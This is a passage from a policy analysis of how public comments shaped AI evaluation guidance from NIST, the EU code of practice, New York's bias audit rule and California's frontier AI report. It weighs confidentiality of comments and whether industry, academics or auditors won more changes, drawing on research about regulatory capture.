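The main practices in the guide include no tests for racial discrimination or for fairness in housing or lending. They do include combining automated tests with human review, as the civil rights groups had asked NIST to do. That is standard advice in the field, so at most the guide matches the groups' request, which does not show that the request influenced it.

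### A summary without names

California took a different approach with its 2025 report on frontier AI policy, which Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to write after he vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced models. The group received more than 60 submissions on its March draft and published a summary of the feedback and of its changes, without naming the commenters. The report, finalized in June, recommends policies such as independent testing but doesn't specify how to run a test.

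A summary like this can provide a documented link, because the drafters themselves connect a change with the comments. But readers can't tell whose comments led to the changes. Suppose companies sent 20 submissions and everyone else sent 40, and the summary lists 12 changes, each made in response to a different submission. The summary would be the same whether all 12 of those submissions came from companies or none did. Companies' success rate would be 60% in the first case and zero in the second, while everyone else's would be zero in the first and 30% in the second.

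NIST did nearly the opposite with its risk framework, posting the comments with names but not explaining individual changes.

| Process | Comments public? | Names public? | Reasons given? | Changes marked? | Highest grade outsiders can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Only if commenters post them | Only if commenters post them | No revision yet | No revision yet | None yet; shared wording later, or a documented link if NIST explains its changes |
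| NIST SP 2400-801 | Not established | Not established | Consultation still open | Consultation still open | None yet |
| White House framework | No open consultation | Press reports name three reviewers | No | No public text as of September 2026 | None |
| International network's guide | No known open consultation | No | No | No known public draft | Matching request, using letters sent elsewhere |
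| California report | In summary | No | In summary | In summary | Documented link to unnamed commenters |
| NIST risk framework, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Only in general terms | No | Shared wording |

None of these processes publishes both the comments and a reason for each decision. Standards committees record both in comment tables, which outsiders can seldom read. To compare the success of companies and independent experts, a researcher would need the rejected requests as well as the accepted ones, but a list of changes leaves out most of the rejected ones.

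### When is confidentiality justified?

The case for confidentiality is strongest when a comment contains dangerous information. A biologist commenting on the uplift draft might explain which laboratory steps beginners usually get wrong, so that evaluators know what to measure. Someone planning an attack could use the same explanation to decide where to get help.

Canada's AI Safety Institute faced a similar problem in its advice on publishing test results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result. UK AISI summarises the approach as openness with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold details such as datasets on biological weapons or ways to bypass a model's safeguards. An agency could treat comments the same way by publishing each letter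 with any dangerous paragraphs removed.

This argument gives little support to NIST's plan for AI 800-2. Most advice on choosing a benchmark or calculating a margin of error would not help an attacker. The three known letters are already public, and none contains anything that looks dangerous. NIST was also willing to post comments on its drafts about protecting sensitive government information, where security seems a greater concern.

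Trade secrets are a reason to withhold parts of some comments. A developer might explain that a proposed test would take 4,000 hours of computing time on its unreleased model, and a competitor could use that figure to estimate the model's size. The developer could put the figure in a confidential annex and state publicly that the test takes too much computing time. Readers would know the developer's objection, even though they couldn't check the figure.

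Redaction is less effective at protecting candour. Small evaluation firms often depend on developers for access to models, so a firm might not want to complain publicly that a developer had given it only three days for a test. Removing the firm's name from the published comment might not conceal its identity if only a few firms had tested that model. Confidentiality could protect independent experts as well as companies. It could also make comments more useful, since a trade association writing privately has less need to impress its members.

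Errors in private comments are harder to correct because independent experts can't object to claims they never see. The closed workshops for the EU code had the same problem. Companies in regular contact with NIST's AI centre may learn what others have asked for, but a volunteer group usually won't.

An agency can reduce these problems without identifying every commenter. It could label each comment by the type of commenter, such as "model developer" or "independent evaluator", and record its decision on each request. Researchers could then compare how often each group's requests succeeded, even if they couldn't trace a sentence to a particular firm. The agency could also wait to publish this information until the final text is out, so commenters would worry less that publicity will affect the negotiations.

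NIST has already published an analysis of the responses to its consultation on agent security. That consultation had no draft to revise, so the analysis could only describe what people had said. For AI 800-2, NIST could also publish what it decided about each request, even if it kept every email private.

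## Do industry or expert voices dominate?

Companies did not consistently get the most changes, although they had the best access to the drafters of the EU code and have a standing channel to NIST's AI centre. They did best on the EU code, where the drafters needed their signatures. In New York and in NIST's risk framework, most of the technical changes made evaluation stricter, and several of them match requests from academics or auditors.

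### Four meanings of "dominate"

A group can dominate a consultation by sending the most comments, supplying the most evidence, having the most access to the drafters or getting the most changes made. A group that leads in one of these ways doesn't always lead in the others.

Businesses and their associations sent about half of the comments on NIST's risk framework, far more than universities. But Tran and colleagues found that universities cite more sources than companies in comments of equal length. Fewer than one in ten of the organisations working on the EU code were developers, yet only developers had workshops with the drafters from the start. In NIST's framework, edits from Berkeley researchers had more effect than Amazon's on what organisations measure.

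The number of comments is an especially poor guide to success. According to *Public Pressure*, a chapter of Judge-Lord's study of US rulemaking, 100 organisations mobilised more than 80% of public comments, and most of them lobby in the same public interest coalitions. But *Policy Influence* finds little evidence that their campaigns directly increase lobbying success. Support from members of Congress does help a coalition, but those members disproportionately side with coalitions led by business.

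### Is there a bias towards business?

The best-known studies of US rules disagree about whether business dominates. Marissa Martino Golden analysed the comments on eight federal rules for *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) and found no consistent advantage for business. Agencies generally resisted major changes. When they did change a rule, they tended to favour commenters who supported the proposal over those who criticised it, according to a summary in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011).

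Yackee and Yackee (2006) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Bias Towards Business?* They analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from four agencies, covering 1994 to 2001. The rules had attracted relatively little public attention, and businesses sent 57% of the comments. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and other commenters did not, and that the influence of business grew with its share of the comments.

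Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. If 70% of all rules shift towards business after comments, there is still a 45% chance that five or fewer will do so in a random sample of eight, which would look like no clear pattern. Golden's study could therefore have missed a moderate bias.

The bias toward business in the larger study may not extend to rules that both sides contest, because opponents of business often stay away from obscure rules like the ones it covered. NIST's drafts on evaluation are probably closer to those rules than the EU code is, because the code attracted campaign groups, members of parliament and the press. If the pattern holds for NIST, business should have more influence over any guidance on agent security than it had over the risk framework, because it sent a larger share of the listed filings on agent security.

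Changes that favor industry can also have an innocent explanation. Companies know how a rule would work in practice, so they may be right more often about its technical faults. The agency may also have proposed a stricter rule than it wanted because it expected to retreat. Wagner and colleagues consider whether the EPA issues very strict proposals because it anticipates pressure from industry. If an agency wants 50 trials per test, proposes 100 and then lowers the number to 50, a researcher who compares the two texts will record a win for industry, even though the agency got what it wanted.

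### Access before and after the comment period

Comparing a proposal with the final rule also misses any influence companies had before the proposal was published. Wagner and colleagues found that, for 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, the agency recorded an average of 84 informal contacts with industry per rule before publishing a proposal, compared with nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. (These averages give a ratio of 120 to 1 between industry and public interest groups, although the paper says at least 170 to 1.) Industry also sent more than 81% of the formal public comments, a much smaller imbalance than in the informal contacts.

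Some of this contact was unavoidable, because the EPA can't set limits for coke ovens without learning how they work, and the companies that run them have that information. But one company official described spending nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, complete with a preamble, and giving it to the EPA before the agency had really begun its own work. The official thought it had "a tremendous impact". If so, the company's ideas were already in the proposed rule, and comparing it with the final rule would not show the company's influence.

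US agencies try to settle the main questions before publishing a proposed rule, because courts make them hold another round of comments if they then change it too much. This doesn't apply to voluntary guidance, so early access should matter somewhat less at NIST than at the EPA. It still matters because the first draft determines what everyone else comments on. Companies worked with NIST before its benchmark draft and met the EU drafters before theirs.

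Access after the comment period can matter too. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 regulations that the White House budget office reviewed. Lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the rules. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. If some developers saw the final EU code before publication, they had a similar advantage.

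### Can technical material crowd others out?

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) argues that companies can gain control over regulation through the volume and complexity of what they submit, without persuading or befriending anyone. US law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive but doesn't limit their length or number, so well-funded groups have little reason to be brief. As the file grows, following it costs more, and charities find the issues harder to explain to their donors. Groups with little money drop out, leaving the agency with detailed material from one side, backed by a credible threat to sue.

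Wagner's theory differs from older theories of capture, in which companies win over officials with gifts or the prospect of a job. In Wagner's account, officials can lose control even if they are determined to resist. The companies don't have to intend this, since each may only be trying to make its comment complete.

Two recent studies disagree about the theory. Spangher and colleagues say their data confirm it, because 63% of industry's claims are about economic costs and benefits and 67% of law firms' claims are about legal questions, which agencies have to address. Tran and colleagues find little support for it in comments on AI, where companies cite less than most other groups.

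Neither result directly tests the theory's prediction that rising costs will drive poorer groups away, because neither study measures whether they left. The figures on economic claims are also weak support for a theory about technical detail. In the same data, scientific and technical claims make up about 15% of industry's claims and 14% of expert organisations' claims, so industry was hardly more technical than the experts.

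The lists of commenters on NIST's risk framework come closer to testing whether civil society organisations leave, as Wagner predicts, though the test is small. Most trade associations came back for the second draft, but almost no civil society organisations did. Ten other civil society organisations joined, so their number barely fell, but the framework lost experienced commenters from civil society.

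The theory also needs adjusting for voluntary guidance. Nobody is likely to sue NIST over an unanswered comment on a benchmark, so the agency can skim a 200-page submission, which the EPA can't do. But other participants who want to follow the discussion still have to read the submission.

### Does a favourable rule prove capture?

Research on AI policy gives several reasons to expect industry capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to rapid innovation, companies' superior information and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Tran and colleagues summarise related work. Wei and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), examine capture in AI governance, where regulators rely on technical expertise that companies are often best placed to produce. Birhane and colleagues (2026) add that capture can work through how evidence is produced and framed. Yew and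 Judge (2025) argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

*Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may expose it to capture, while Yew and Judge worry about companies escaping binding rules. Both can happen with evaluation standards. A large developer may want a weak test because it is cheap, but it may also welcome an expensive one, such as an uplift study with 500 participants, if smaller competitors can't afford it. A researcher therefore can't identify capture just by checking whether a standard became stricter.

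The political scientist Daniel Carpenter warns in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) that a rule matching an industry's preferences is not, by itself, proof of capture. The industry and the public may want the same thing, or the regulator may have reached the same view independently. Showing capture also requires evidence that another rule would have served the public better and that the industry's pressure explains why the regulator didn't choose it.

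NIST's adoption of marginal risk suits companies that release open models, but it can also be defended on its merits. The case for industry capture is somewhat stronger for the EU code's treatment of discrimination, because the AI Act gives discrimination as an example of systemic risk. However, the drafters had a legal argument for the change.

### Who counts as industry?

Industry and expert voices overlap, because many people who know how to test advanced models work for the companies that build them. Others depend on those companies for funding or for access to unreleased models. Tran and colleagues cite research on how AI companies control data and computing power, pay for academic work and sponsor academic events. A university evaluator may therefore have as much reason to avoid offending a developer as an evaluator who works for one.

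Experts who depend on industry for funding or access can still give sound advice, but their dependence is worth knowing about. Tran and colleagues describe a study of US tobacco rules by Hemmerich and colleagues (2017), which found that opponents relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or lacked peer review. Counting citations would not reveal this difference. Agencies could ask commenters on evaluation drafts to disclose who funds their research and which developers give them access.

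Audit firms are also hard to classify, because their expertise and their commercial interest favor the same positions. Business had much more success in New York if audit firms count as industry than if they count as independent experts.

Organisations of the same type differ widely in how often they cite their own work. Tran and colleagues estimate that the middle 95% of organisations within a type do so at between 0.17 and 5.85 times the typical rate. This 34-fold range is larger than any difference between the types. Whether a comment comes from a company or a charity is therefore a poor guide to how heavily it relies on its author's own research.

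Companies disagree about testing as well. Anthropic's chief executive supported mandatory external evaluation in the EU, while other providers wanted it to be voluntary. Developers of open and closed models also have different interests in how NIST measures misuse risk, since closed developers might benefit from a test that made open release harder. But this split did not appear in the response from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include developers of closed models. The Forum asked NIST to be consistent with the Commerce Department report that recommended considering marginal risk.

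### What the graded changes show

Together, the New York rule, NIST's two documents and the EU code contain 41 graded changes. This table sorts them by who made the closest known request.

| Source of the closest known request | Documented link | Shared wording | Matching request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that build or use AI, and their associations | 3 | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| Academics, think tanks and campaign groups | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
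| Audit firms | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Several types of commenter, or unnamed ones | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| No known request | – | – | – | 9 |

Industry has the largest total, but it also made many of the requests, and the table leaves out those that failed. Another clue is whether the changes made the texts looser or stricter. Here, a "looser" text is less demanding of the company or employer responsible for the test, and a "stricter" one is more demanding.

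| Text | Looser | Stricter | Neither, or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bias audit | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| NIST risk framework | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| NIST misuse guidance (AI 800-1) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| EU code | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 18 | 6 |

Some of these classifications are debatable, and a simple count gives a new line in a report the same weight as a new duty. In New York, deleting two words from the definition of covered tools may matter more than all five stricter changes, because a tool outside the definition needs no audit.

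If industry dominated, most changes would loosen the standards and match its requests. The EU code largely fits this pattern, since seven of its changes reduced developers' duties and providers are the only group that the drafters named in the documented links. The other texts fit less well. New York kept strict rules on auditors' independence over the objections of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and NIST recommended more testing in most of its changes to its risk framework. The NIST changes are weaker evidence against industry dominance because companies can ignore voluntary guidance, whereas New York's rule is binding.

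If industry does not dominate, independent experts should succeed about as often as companies when their proposals are equally specific. They did on NIST's risk framework, where the Berkeley researchers' edits fared as well as Amazon's. Both cases of shared wording also come from academics. But the experts' successes mostly required little from companies. For example, the five details that Stanford researchers wanted evaluators to record take minutes to write down. NIST did not adopt the safety cases that GovAI's researchers requested, and New York did not extend its audits to age and disability. The main exception is the EU's duty to use external evaluators, an expensive requirement that safety organisations had wanted.

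A third possibility is that drafters make their own decisions and use comments to support them. This would explain why they made nine changes that no one is known to have requested, and why they so often altered what commenters proposed, as NIST did with a trade association's sentence about risks that are hard to measure. Research on binding rules is also consistent with this. Love found that agencies often cite comments without changing the rule, and Tran and colleagues report that large computational studies find at best weak associations between requests and final texts.

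The weakness of this explanation is that it can fit almost any result. If drafters accept a comment, they may have agreed with it already, and if they reject it, they were using their own judgement. It does imply that drafters won't give up something they want because of feedback. The EU drafters appear to have done so when they narrowed the duty to use external evaluators after providers objected. They broadened it again one draft later, which suggests that the providers had not persuaded them that the broader duty was a bad idea.

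The evidence better fits a more modest version, in which drafters decide within limits set by the people whose cooperation they need. The EU drafters needed developers to sign and mostly loosened requirements, while New York needed no signatures and mostly tightened them. Four texts are too few to establish this, especially since they also differ in subject, legal force and date.

The changes to NIST's misuse guidance are the hardest to explain. Companies did not have to sign the guidance, yet NIST loosened five recommendations. It also dropped its advice to set a risk limit before testing, though no known comment had asked for that. NIST may have changed its mind, or it may have wanted to keep the goodwill of developers whose models it tests. A company may also have asked for this privately.
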